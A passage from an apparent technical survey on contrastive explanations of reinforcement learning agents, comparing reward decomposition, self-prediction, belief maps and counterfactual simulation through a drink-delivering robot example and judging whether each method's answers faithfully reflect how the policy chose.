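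Miller's definition can't be used to detect this mistake, because he assumes that the explainer has complete knowledge. He does specify which variables should cause which in the equations. A spider's genes, not its legs, make it a spider, but in a model of the classifier the legs cause the label, because the program uses them to choose it. Likewise, water causes spills in the building, but a model of the robot's choice should include water only if the network responds to it.

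Miller adds that an explanation should tell the asker something new. An auditor standing at the junction can already see that the strip runs along B, but doesn't know that C = T. Miller's more general definition covers this case because it lets an explanation include a rule of the model as well as the values of its variables.

### How much the foil covers

The expected return of 2 for corridor A assumes that the robot goes all the way through. Suppose instead that the foil is a single step into A, after which the learned policy takes over again, and that the water is further in. The robot would turn back towards the strip, having wasted two steps, and finish with 10 − 9 = 1. B is better by one point if the robot persists with the foil, and by two if it returns to its policy. Both comparisons are correct, but they use different foils. A Q-value for one step into A assumes that the robot then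 returns to its policy. A person who asks why the robot didn't take the short route probably means the whole route, so someone has to specify a foil policy that keeps going. In the corridor example, "taking A" will mean going all the way through.

The foil can also be a policy for every day the robot works, such as "always take A". A is worth 6 on days when it is dry. If A is dry on a fraction d of days, always taking A earns 2 + 4d on average, while always taking B earns 3. Always taking A is better if A is dry on more than a quarter of days. The robot's choice today could therefore be right even if its habit of following the strip into B lowers its average reward.

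Some problems are visible only as habits. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. There may be nothing odd about any one of these choices, so asking about a single one would miss the problem. They pooled the papers from three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and counted 105 that explain single actions, 11 that explain sequences and 192 that explain whole policies. None let the user pick out a recurring behaviour and ask about it. They propose defining a behaviour as any function m that assigns a number to a policy π, with higher numbers for policies that show more of it. For a contrast between two actions given the same observation o, the number is

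m(π) = π(a_P | o) − π(a_Q | o),

which is how much more likely the policy is to take the first action than the second. They have not yet built a method that explains such numbers.

This formula also helps with policies that choose at random. Suppose the robot's network gave B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1, and the robot took A. Lewis argues that nobody can explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, however likely either was, because the same events would have led up to either. In a computer, the auditor could point to the random number the program drew, but that number has nothing to do with what the robot learned. The auditor can still ask why the network gave B a probability 0.8 higher than A's.

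### Inputs, results or training

The auditor also has to choose whether the answer should cite an input to the policy, the results that each option would probably have had, or something that happened in training. The table gives an answer of each kind for two foils. It adds two details to the example: the robot sets off when it senses a drink on its tray, and standing still earns 0.

| Answer in terms of | Why B rather than A? | Why B rather than standing still? |
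|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The strip runs along B | There is a drink on the tray |
| Expected results | B costs 3 more in steps but saves 4 in expected spills, so it is better by 1 | Delivery earns 10 and the steps cost 7, so B is better by 3 |
| Training | Following the strip led to fewer spills | Delivering drinks earned more than staying put |

Each answer here is correct only for its own foil. The strip doesn't explain why the robot moved at all, and the reward for delivery doesn't explain which corridor it took. The expected results are true of the building, but they don't show that the robot compared them.

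Answers about training can be hard to check. Rachum and colleagues describe a method by Hu and colleagues that scores each piece of recent experience by whether it pushed the policy towards the action in question. The scores cover only one round of training, so they miss any effect an experience had by changing what the agent later did and learned from.

The auditor's loose question might now become, "In today's state, which input made the final policy take corridor B rather than go all the way through A?" If the answer is "the strip", the robot will go through A when someone moves the strip there. If the answer is "the water", the robot will go through A when someone dries A and wets B but leaves the strip where it is. Either prediction could be false, so the auditor can check the answer.

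### Questions that go wrong from the start

Some foils are impossible. If someone asks why the robot didn't fly over the water, nothing can satisfy CC3, because no situation in the model would lead it to fly. Miller thinks the answer should point out that the foil is impossible, without citing any difference. A less obvious case is an action that the robot could physically perform but that its network doesn't select in any state. No change to the corridors would produce that action, so the auditor would have to ask about training instead.

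Other foils share the cause the auditor has in mind. Miller describes a planning program choosing between two actions. One achieves goals 1 and 3, and the other achieves goals 2 and 3. The program has goals 1 and 3, so it picks the first action. Goal 3 doesn't explain the choice, because either action would have achieved it. Similarly, "because of the strip" is a faithful answer to why the robot was in corridor B, but it doesn't explain why the robot kept to the left side rather than the right.

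A foil can also differ from the fact in too many ways. Corridors A and B differ in length, water and paint, and Lipton left open what an explanation should cite when there are several differences. A comparison holds fixed whatever the two sides share, so the auditor could look for a floor with two dry corridors of equal length, only one of which has a painted strip.

Finally, a question can presuppose a goal that the policy doesn't have. Miller's planner stores its goals as variables, so a question can refer to them, but the robot's network may contain no such variables. Suppose an auditor asks why the robot avoided the water by taking B rather than by steering round the puddle. Someone could truthfully reply that the puddle spans the corridor, and the auditor would still believe that the robot was trying to avoid water.

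Gijsbers's thesis has a similar case, in which someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear when he had meant to eat both. A correct answer has to begin by correcting the question's assumption. Here it would begin by saying that the robot wasn't avoiding the water, but the auditor can't say that without already knowing what the robot responds to. Rachum and colleagues found only three papers in the surveys that try to explain what an agent is aiming at. Until the auditor has evidence about the robot's aim, it is safer to ask why it took B rather than A, without mentioning a purpose.

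## Reading the answer off the agent's value estimates

If the robot computes a Q-value for each corridor and takes the higher one, an auditor can look up the two numbers. Suppose they match the true returns, 3 for B and 2 for A. "Because 3 is more than 2" is then a correct answer, but the auditor still doesn't know whether B scored higher because of spills, walking time or something else. Several methods split Q-values into parts that people can compare. Whether the comparison gives the reason for the choice depends mostly on whether the agent used those numbers to choose.

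### One estimate for each kind of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding several kinds together, as in the corridor example, and the agent normally learns only from the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept the kinds separate. Their agent learns one Q-value for each kind of reward c and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

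It takes the action with the highest sum. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract part by part:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

They call the list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. Positive bars are reasons for a₁ and negative bars are reasons against it. If the robot treats going through a whole corridor as one action, its answer to "why B rather than A?" looks like this:

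| Kind of reward | Estimate for B | Estimate for A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Time | −7 | −4 | −3 |
| Spills | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Some reward functions have many more parts. The one for the video game Dota 2 had over ten, and a chart that long is hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two halves. The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages that add up to more than d, the total size of its disadvantages. For the robot, d is 3 and the spill difference is 4, so the spill advantage alone is enough.

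The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why every member of MSX⁺ is necessary. Let v be the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v. The robot's MSX⁺ contains only spills, so v is 0 and MSX⁻ contains only time.

A reason can be sufficient for a choice even if the choice didn't depend on it. If B also saved 4 in expected collisions, either spills or collisions alone would outweigh the extra time, and the minimal explanation would include only one of them. Without that one, B would still be ahead by 1. An auditor who wants to know what would change the choice needs the full list of differences.

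The answer also depends on how many steps the foil covers. If the foil is a single step into A, the robot turns back before it reaches the water, and A's parts are 10 for delivery, −9 for time and 0 for spills. The time difference becomes +2 and the spill difference disappears, so the answer changes from "B is slower but avoids spills" to "B is quicker". A hierarchical policy, where a high-level policy picks a sub-task and a low-level one carries it out, could let the auditor compare whole corridors. Saulières lists a 2023 system by Rietz and colleagues that combines such a policy with reward decomposition.

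### Accurate estimates and faithful ones

An earlier method, called HRA, also learned one Q-value for each kind of reward, but it trained each as if the agent would always do what was best for that kind alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agent instead finds the action with the highest total Q-value in the next state, then updates every Q-value on the assumption that it will take that action. They proved that if the agent stores its Q-values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, each one converges to its correct value under the best policy.

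They tested neural-network versions in CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true values. Their method's average error fell to nearly zero, while HRA's remained large. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the game ended, instead of moving up to collect 15 points. Its estimates for staying in the game included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, but it never collected either.

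Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that HRA's explanations can be misleading. The explanations were misleading as forecasts, but the agent did choose by adding up these estimates, so its mistaken estimate of gold really was the reason it walked into the wall. An answer can be faithful to how the agent chose and still report a false belief, if "belief" means only a number that the agent uses.

Their method also gave an answer that a bystander probably would not have given. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, designers add "shaping" rewards for things like slowing down and approaching the landing pad, to guide the agent while it learns. The charts showed that the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the agent's choice to fire its engine near the ground. The crash penalty hardly mattered, although one might expect it to be the main reason.

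### Predicting events and dates

People may want to hear about something other than rewards. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built an agent that predicts features of its own future, such as how much damage each side will do in a battle. A second network, the combining function C, turns these predictions F into a Q-value:

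Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a))

For the robot, F could contain the expected number of deliveries, steps and spills, which are 1, 7 and 0 for corridor B and 1, 4 and 0.5 for A. If C multiplies them by 10, −1 and −8 and adds the results, the differences are the same as before. But C can also be non-linear, in which case no fixed weights exist. Lin and colleagues then use integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the foil's predictions to the fact's and averages how strongly the Q-value responds to each feature along the way. This gives weights θᵢ for which

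Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ θᵢ (Fᵢ(s, a) − Fᵢ(s, b))

They call an explanation sound if it accounts for the whole difference in this way. They also explain that the predictions have to feed into the Q-value, because otherwise an agent could make excellent predictions but ignore them when choosing. Differences between the predictions would then not explain its preference.

The extra structure did little harm to performance. Over ten training runs each, the agents matched ordinary DQNs in Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2, the agent with 17 features consistently won nearly 100% of its games. To check the predictions, Lin and colleagues tried every possible action in a set of test states, including actions the agent would not have chosen, and simulated the policy from there. The average prediction error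 was small by the end of training.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Their method replaces each number with a list of the rewards expected at each step:

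- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The undiscounted totals are equal, so the drone goes down because it gets the coins sooner that way. In the submarine game Seaquest, the same kind of list shows that firing now brings a reward earlier than waiting, but makes no lasting difference.

Towers and colleagues added this to existing DQNs for Atari games by retraining, with the original agent as teacher. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly higher than their teachers:

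| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1324.0 | 1444.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2433.0 | 2756.0 |

Training ran about 10% slower, and the retrained agents' Q-values came close to their teachers'. However, the lists explain only the retrained agent. A similar score doesn't show that the original would make the same choice in a particular state, let alone for the same reason, so an auditor would have to deploy the retrained agent or check that the two agree.

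### Whether the agent used the numbers

Suppose the robot has the estimates in the corridor table and always picks the option with the higher total. If someone raised its spill estimate for A from −4 to anything above −3, A's total would exceed B's total of 3 and the robot would take A. Adding the same amount to both delivery estimates would not change its choice. "Because it expected fewer spills in B" is therefore a faithful answer, since the robot chooses by adding and comparing these estimates. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a real robot that chooses this way. For each kind of reward, a network assigns a value to every pixel of the camera image. The robot adds these values at each pixel and acts at the pixel with the highest total.

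Even here, the answer covers only choices the agent made by comparing totals. Many value-based agents occasionally act at random to keep exploring, and Q-values don't explain those moves. The Atari agents of Towers and colleagues acted at random with a probability of 0.01.

Actor-critic agents are different, because the trained actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) notes that in PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the critic "performs no function at evaluation time". Deleting the critic after training would not change the robot's route. *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes only the actor interpretable for the same reason.

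The critic's estimates during training helped to form the actor's habits, because training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a "learned measuring instrument". But the critic's current estimates may not explain what the actor learned from earlier ones. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) points out that the critic has to keep changing because the policy it evaluates keeps changing. PPO's critic, like A3C's, also does not give separate estimates for A and B.

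A critic can even rely on information the policy never had. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares two critics for a model learning to solve mathematics problems. One received only the actor's inputs, and the other also received extra information. At the last token of a response, the better-informed critic explained 97% of the variation in returns, compared with 53% for the other. Yet the trained models' accuracy on the validation problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. If the robot's critic had a moisture sensor and its actor didn't, the critic's estimates could suggest the answer "because A is wet" even though the actor had no way of detecting water.

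Some agents have no critic. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that GRPO training compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The finished policy therefore comes with no value estimates for an auditor to read.

Designers can connect the actor and critic more closely. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) proposes an agent whose actor and critic each compute a weighted sum of K components, using the same weights G₁ to G_K. Changing one of these weights changes both the action and the value estimate, so an auditor could test the weights as possible causes of the action. However, the actor still doesn't choose by comparing the Q-values of two actions, so agreement between the actor and critic alone wouldn't show that a particular difference in value produced the action.

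### Predictions fitted to a finished policy

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) can produce the same bar charts for any policy without changing it. It runs a trained policy on recorded network conditions and measures how much of each kind of reward the policy collects. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so the data also cover actions the policy wouldn't normally take. It then trains a separate network to predict these returns from a state and an action.

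One CrystalBox example is a policy that sets the quality of a streamed video. The policy chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked very similar. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would make the video stall in the first state but not in the second. LIME, a popular tool that scores the inputs to a decision, did not explain the difference because it picked out the same inputs for both qualities in both states.

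Patel and colleagues checked the predictions against runs on held-out recordings. CrystalBox had lower errors than two methods that sample possible futures from old recordings, both for actions the policy took and for those it didn't. This held for every kind of reward in both video streaming and internet congestion control. CrystalBox also took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling. When they trained the predictor and the policy together, giving the predictor more weight made the policy worse without improving the predictions.

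CrystalBox calls this a test of fidelity, but it measures how well the predictions match future returns, not whether they match the way the policy chooses. CrystalBox connects the two by arguing that the controller selects actions to maximise future returns. The controller was trained to maximise them, but so was the robot that follows the strip. With enough data on both corridors, CrystalBox would correctly report −3 for time and +4 for spills for that robot. It would report the same for a robot that detected water, or for one that always turned left and happened to find B there.

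CrystalBox is better supported as a way to answer questions about training. Patel and colleagues asked why a video streaming policy lowered the quality even when conditions seemed good. When the penalty for stalling had a weight of 100, it was usually the largest difference in the value estimates. With weights of 25 and 10, the policy lowered the quality less often in these states, and stalling was less often the main difference. This suggests that the heavy penalty had made the policy cautious, but an auditor still wouldn't know what the policy reacted to when it lowered the quality.

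Newer tools make such answers easier to request. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn a person's question into a call to the right explanation tool. It was tested on an actor-critic agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A language model rewrites the reward function to return each part separately, and a simulator then shows when each part would arrive. The user can ask about a foil that lasts for several steps, or about a completely different control policy. The system matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool, which is a useful measure of how well it understands questions but doesn't show whether its answers name the cause. The returns also come from simulated runs rather than the agent's own critic, so they describe what would happen and not what the agent estimated.

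Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, study agents with several objectives, such as speed and saving energy, and write that few methods exist for explaining them. They sort an agent's behaviour into groups, such as long leaps and short strides, and train imitations of the agent, each leaving out one group. Changes in the returns then indicate which behaviour serves which objective. The method suits questions about an agent's habits better than questions about a single decision, such as one turn at a junction.

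### Actions the agent has seldom tried

A contrastive answer needs an estimate for the foil as well as the fact. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that their explanations require accurate values for actions the agent doesn't prefer, and that the agent can learn these only by exploring enough during training. Suppose the robot tried corridor A three times and spilled the drink each time, which has a one in eight chance. It might then estimate the expected penalty for spills in A as 8 instead of 4, and A's total as −2. The chart would show B ahead by 5, when the true difference is 1. If the robot then avoided A, it would have little opportunity to correct the mistake.

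In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) measured this problem. They trained a simulated taxi with Q-learning, then trained separate predictors to estimate the probability of events such as refuelling or dropping off a passenger at each future step. The predictions showed, for example, that with 10 units of fuel the taxi would usually fetch its passenger directly, but with 9 it would refuel first. Because the simulation was small, they could calculate the true probabilities and compare them with the predictions in every state the taxi encountered in 10,000 episodes.

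The mean squared errors were tiny and broadly similar for chosen and unchosen actions, at most about 0.0006 for any event. The largest errors, averaged over ten repetitions of the test, were a different matter:

| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, unchosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
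| Getting stuck in traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. This is reasonable for typical questions, but an auditor often asks about one unusual decision. The penalty for running out of fuel is 100 points, so an error of 0.34 in its probability could shift the expected reward at that step by 34 points, more than the 20 points the taxi earns for a successful trip. Part of the gap between the columns may arise because each state has more unchosen actions than chosen ones, which gives extreme errors more chances to occur.

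Unfamiliar situations cause similar trouble. Lin and colleagues found that their Cart Pole agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was near the right edge of the track. When they mirrored the state, putting the cart near the left edge, the agent still pushed left. The explanation showed that it gave too much weight to the pole's angle. They presume it had rarely met such situations in training. In Tug of War, an agent lost a base because it overestimated the benefit of attacking elsewhere. They traced this to a training opponent that had never beaten the agent with that kind of attack.

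In these two games the explanations were useful because the agents had acted on the faulty estimates. The taxi did not use its predictors to choose actions, so an auditor would learn nothing about why it turned left from an error in one of them.

### What the estimate depends on

Even when the robot chooses by adding up its estimates, the bar for spills doesn't show why the robot expected fewer spills in B. Suppose its spill estimate depends only on the blue strip and its time estimate only on the corridor's length. If someone moves the strip to the wet corridor, A, the robot will estimate A at 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 and B at 10 − 7 − 4 = −1. It will walk into the water, and the chart will list "fewer spills" as a reason for choosing A. The chart reports the estimates accurately, although A is actually worth 2 and B is worth 3.

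Researchers have tried to fill this gap by adding importance maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a user study of reward bars, computes a separate map for each bar because the network may rely on different parts of the input for different kinds of reward. Towers and colleagues do the same for rewards at different times. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the map for the next step's reward highlights the ball, while the map for a reward 40 steps away emphasises the bricks more.

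Towers and colleagues note that this fits what people would expect. But the importance maps for the Pong agents also looked sensible, and those agents failed once Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent. If a map for the spill bar highlighted the strip, the auditor would have a good hypothesis. To confirm it, they would still have to move the strip without moving the water and check whether the spill estimate and the robot's route both changed.

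## Comparing the futures of the two choices

A value estimate reduces a future to one number or a few. Another kind of answer describes the future itself, for example that if the robot had taken corridor A, it would have arrived sooner, with a 50% chance of spilling the drink. To produce such answers, a tool usually runs the policy forward twice in a simulator, once with the fact and once with the foil, and reports the differences. The reported differences can be accurate even if the policy never compared the two futures, so an auditor has to distinguish what would happen from what the agent had learned to expect.

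### Turning the foil into a policy

An early method of this kind comes from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The foil here is a whole route, so the tool has to turn it into a policy that it can run. It does this by adding a second set of values to the agent's own:

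Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's learned Q-value, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's question. Their sum is Q_f, which the agent uses to choose actions in its usual way. It can still skip a requested action if that lets it perform more requested actions later.

The tool learns Q_I in simulation by giving the agent an extra reward for each requested action:

R_I(s_i, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) · w(s_i, s_t) · [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

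Here s_t is the state the user asked about, s_i is a state in the simulation, a_f is the requested action, and a_t is the agent's usual action. λ is the agent's discount factor, λ_f is the discount factor for the bonus, and ε sets how strongly the agent should prefer the requested action.

The part in square brackets should measure how far the requested action's reward falls short. As printed, it is negative when the requested action has the lower reward, which would discourage that action, so the two terms are presumably in the wrong order. If the robot treats a whole corridor as one action, the corrected difference is 3 − 2 = 1. With ε = 0.1 and no discounting, the bonus is 1.1, which raises A from 2 to 3.1, just above B. But if the robot decides step by step, the first step has a reward of −1 in either corridor and gets no bonus. A working version would probably have to compare long-term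 values instead of immediate rewards.

The weight w makes the foil fade out as the simulation moves away from the starting state:

w(s_i, s_t) = exp(−(d / σ)²)

The distance between the two states is d, and σ controls how long the foil lasts. If d counts steps and σ is 1, the weights for the four steps through corridor A are 1, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0001, so the robot would probably turn back. With σ = 4, they are 1, 0.94, 0.78 and 0.57, so the robot has more reason to go all the way through. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, by which time the agent is following its own policy again.

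### Running both policies and describing the difference

The tool also needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If there isn't one, the developers can train one separately from the agent. The tool then simulates each policy from the starting state, repeatedly picking an action under that policy and moving to the most likely next state.

Grid coordinates mean little to most users, so a set of classifiers translates each simulated step into descriptions. Some recognise situations, such as being next to the monster. Others predict outcomes, such as falling into a trap, which the designer can mark as good or bad. The tool then compares the descriptions for the two policies. It can report what happens only under the agent's own policy, or everything that happens under either policy but not both. For the robot, the first report would include the longer walk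 but omit the spill, which happens only under the foil. The second would include both.

Following only the likeliest future can also make a good choice look bad. If the chance of a spill in A were 40%, A would be worth 10 − 4 − 3.2 = 2.8, still less than B's 3. But the likeliest trip through A has no spill and returns 6, so B would look worse. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring less likely futures. Van der Waa and colleagues mention a Markov chain as an alternative, which would keep the other possible futures and their probabilities.

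### Showing the action not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents the two futures as a video. Its tool, COViz, forces the agent to take a different action once, then lets the agent follow its own policy for another seven steps. COViz then resets the simulator and continues with the agent's preferred action. In a motorway game, users see the agent's green car and a red rectangle that moves away from it, showing where the car would have gone. The alternative is normally the agent's second-best action, which may not be the one the user has in mind.

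COViz can also pick out the most important moments from many runs. It compares the agent's value estimates for the last states of the two futures:

Im(s_i) = |V(s^p_{i+k}) − V(s^q_{i+k})|

Here p marks the real future, q marks the alternative, and k is the number of steps. Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing moments by the difference between the Q-values of two actions. This didn't work well, because it picked states where the agent quickly returned to its original path and the two futures looked almost identical. They acknowledge that a single forced action is often easy to reverse. The robot, for example, would turn back after one step into A, so its video would show no spill. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

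Kim and colleagues, whose TalkToAgent system explains a controller for four water tanks, allow longer and vaguer foils. If a user asks for "more conservative" behaviour, the system smooths the controller's actions:

new a_t = new a_{t−1} + α(a_t − new a_{t−1})

With α = 0.3, each pump setting moves only 30% of the way towards the controller's choice at each step. An α above 1 gives more aggressive behaviour.

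Amitai and colleagues say that COViz shows what would happen if the agent acted differently but does not explicitly explain why it chose its action, although users can infer something about the agent's preferences from the option it passed up. They suggest adding reward decomposition to explain the choice.

### What the agent had learned to expect

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to recover the future states that lay behind an agent's Q-values. They argue that nobody can work these out from the Q-values after training, and use a small decision problem to prove it:

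| State | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Go to s₁, reward 0 | Go to s₂, reward 0 |
| s₁ | Finish, reward 2 | Finish, reward 1 |
| s₂ | Finish, reward 1 | Finish, reward 2 |

The agent can earn 2 by going through s₁ or through s₂. The value of the starting state is therefore 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so one cannot infer the route from the value. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. They conclude that post-hoc interpretation is impossible whenever a problem has more than one best policy.

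Their solution is to record the expected states during training. A belief map, H(s, a), stores how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action after taking a in s, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α[r_t + γQ(s_{t+1}, m) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

H(s_t, a_t) ← H(s_t, a_t) + α[1_{s_t,a_t} + γH(s_{t+1}, m) − H(s_t, a_t)]

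Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, and m is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state. The term 1_{s_t,a_t} is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. So the first rule adds up rewards, and the second adds up visits to each state and action.

If both tables start at zero, they stay consistent throughout training. This means that multiplying each expected visit by its reward, and adding up the results, gives exactly the Q-value:

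Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′) = Q(s, a)

The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero, and if they are equal before an update, they are equal afterwards, because the update changes both by the same amount. The proof assumes that a given action in a given state always gives the same reward. To satisfy this in blackjack, Yau and colleagues added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

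If a spill counts as a separate state, the robot's map for corridor A would contain 4 steps, 0.5 spills and 1 delivery, which gives a Q-value of −4 − 4 + 10 = 2. A robot that wrongly expected A to be dry but eight steps long would get the same Q-value, −8 + 10 = 2, but its map would contain no spills.

Both maps are consistent with a Q-value of 2, so consistency alone doesn't show that a map is right. The better reason to trust a belief map is that the agent built it from the same experiences as the Q-value, using matching updates.

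In blackjack, the player tries to get close to 21 without going over, and can "hit" to take another card or "stick" to stop. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experiences, using a hand worth 7 against a dealer showing a 5. The second agent's belief map gave a higher probability of going bust after a hit, which explained why it stuck too early. A forward simulation would not reveal this pessimism, because it deals the cards with their real probabilities.

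A belief map can differ from a simulation even if the agent hasn't learned anything false. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing game, one agent could distinguish only 162 combinations of position, speed and angle. A simulation from an exact starting point always gave the same result, but the agent's map covered many possible futures because the agent couldn't tell nearby starting points apart.

### How far the impossibility result reaches

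The proof shows only that the single number V(s₀) is ambiguous. An auditor who had the full table of Q-values and knew where each action leads could tell that the agent would choose a₀ in s₁ and a₁ in s₂, and so could describe what follows either first action. The auditor still couldn't tell which first action the agent would take, but the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, so there may be no fixed answer.

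The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the robot, which has only one best policy. But the two robots that value A at 2 show that Q-values lose information even then. Towers and colleagues make the more general point that nobody can recover a list of expected rewards from its total.

In their conclusion, Yau and colleagues say they proved that no post-hoc method could generate such explanations. That claim is too broad, because an auditor can run the policy, change its inputs or examine the network, as well as use Q-values.

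In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, where the agent would later move and push boxes. These were much more accurate than classifiers that saw only the board. By altering the network's representation of a plan, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one. This is evidence, obtained after training, that the agent had predicted its future and that the prediction affected its actions.

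The guarantee for belief maps depends on starting from zero. Neural networks start with random weights, so Yau and colleagues lose the guarantee when they train one network for Q-values and another for the map. They still found the results informative, but they warn that a failure could mean attributing the wrong intention to an agent. The maps also become unmanageable in large environments, so Yau and colleagues suggest recording human concepts, such as whether a chess move will lead to a pinned knight, instead of individual states.

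Even a perfect belief map has no effect on the agent's actions. If the agent chooses by Q-values, the map can show which expected events made one option score higher, but it can't show which input led the agent to expect them. Reward bars have the same limitation.

### A forecast the policy never made

Suppose the robot's network contains no forecast of spills. If someone asks "why not A?", a tool could still simulate each corridor 1,000 times and find about 500 spills in A and none in B. The answer "had I taken A, I would have had a 50% chance of spilling the drink" is correct. But it is a rationalisation if given as the reason for the robot's choice, and an especially convincing one because the simulations support it.

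The problem is easier to see when the policy chooses badly. If the strip ran along A, the robot would walk through the water, and the tool could no longer explain the choice by its better results. Explanations based on good consequences don't cover bad choices, which auditors often need to explain.

TalkToAgent gives answers of this kind. When a user asked why the controller didn't hold the pumps at two particular settings, the system simulated those settings. One tank rose above its target and another fell below it, so the system called the controller's own actions "superior", which is a good justification for them. When a user asked what the controller was trying to achieve, the system used simulated rewards to answer that it was prioritising the second tank. But the controller is an actor-critic agent, and neither simulation shows that its actor predicted these results.

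Simulations can also use information that wasn't available when the policy acted. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary rollout from a counterfactual that keeps the conditions that actually held. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses such counterfactuals in training to separate the effects of an agent's actions from luck. Suppose the robot would have got through A today without a spill. A would then have returned 6, so B was the worse choice in hindsight. That may be useful to know, but it has no bearing on why the robot took B.

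Some agents do choose by comparing futures. Bush and colleagues give the example of MuZero, which searches through possible futures in a learned model of its environment. An auditor explaining such an agent's choice should use the agent's own model, including any mistakes in it, because a more accurate simulator would predict the outcomes better but show less faithfully how the agent chose.

World action models, a newer kind of robot policy, predict what the robot will see as well as what it should do. The predicted images may not be the reason for the action. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) checks whether they are by corrupting the predicted future inside a trained policy, or reversing its order, while keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how much the actions change.

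A realistic prediction may also fail to match the action that comes with it. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found that in many tasks, predicted futures matched the robot's actions better in successful runs than in failed ones.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions could identify the better action. They restored a simulated robot to 48 decision points and tried 16 options at each, always continuing with the same policy. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while always choosing the best option would have succeeded 79.2%. Choosing by scores based on the predicted futures did little better than choosing at random. At 42 of the 48 points, the 16 options either all succeeded or all failed. A tool that compared only final success would show no difference between the options at those points, even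 though the robot still picked one.

### Errors in the simulator

The simulated futures may be wrong. For the robot, A returns 10 − 4 − 8p on average, where p is the chance of a spill. If the simulator's estimate of p is below 37.5%, A will appear better than B.

Ruggeri and colleagues warn that small errors accumulate when a learned model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, only about 37% of 100-step simulations would be error-free. They add that a limited number of simulated runs captures only some of the possible futures. As with value estimates, simulations are likely to be less reliable for the foil, because the agent has seldom tried it.

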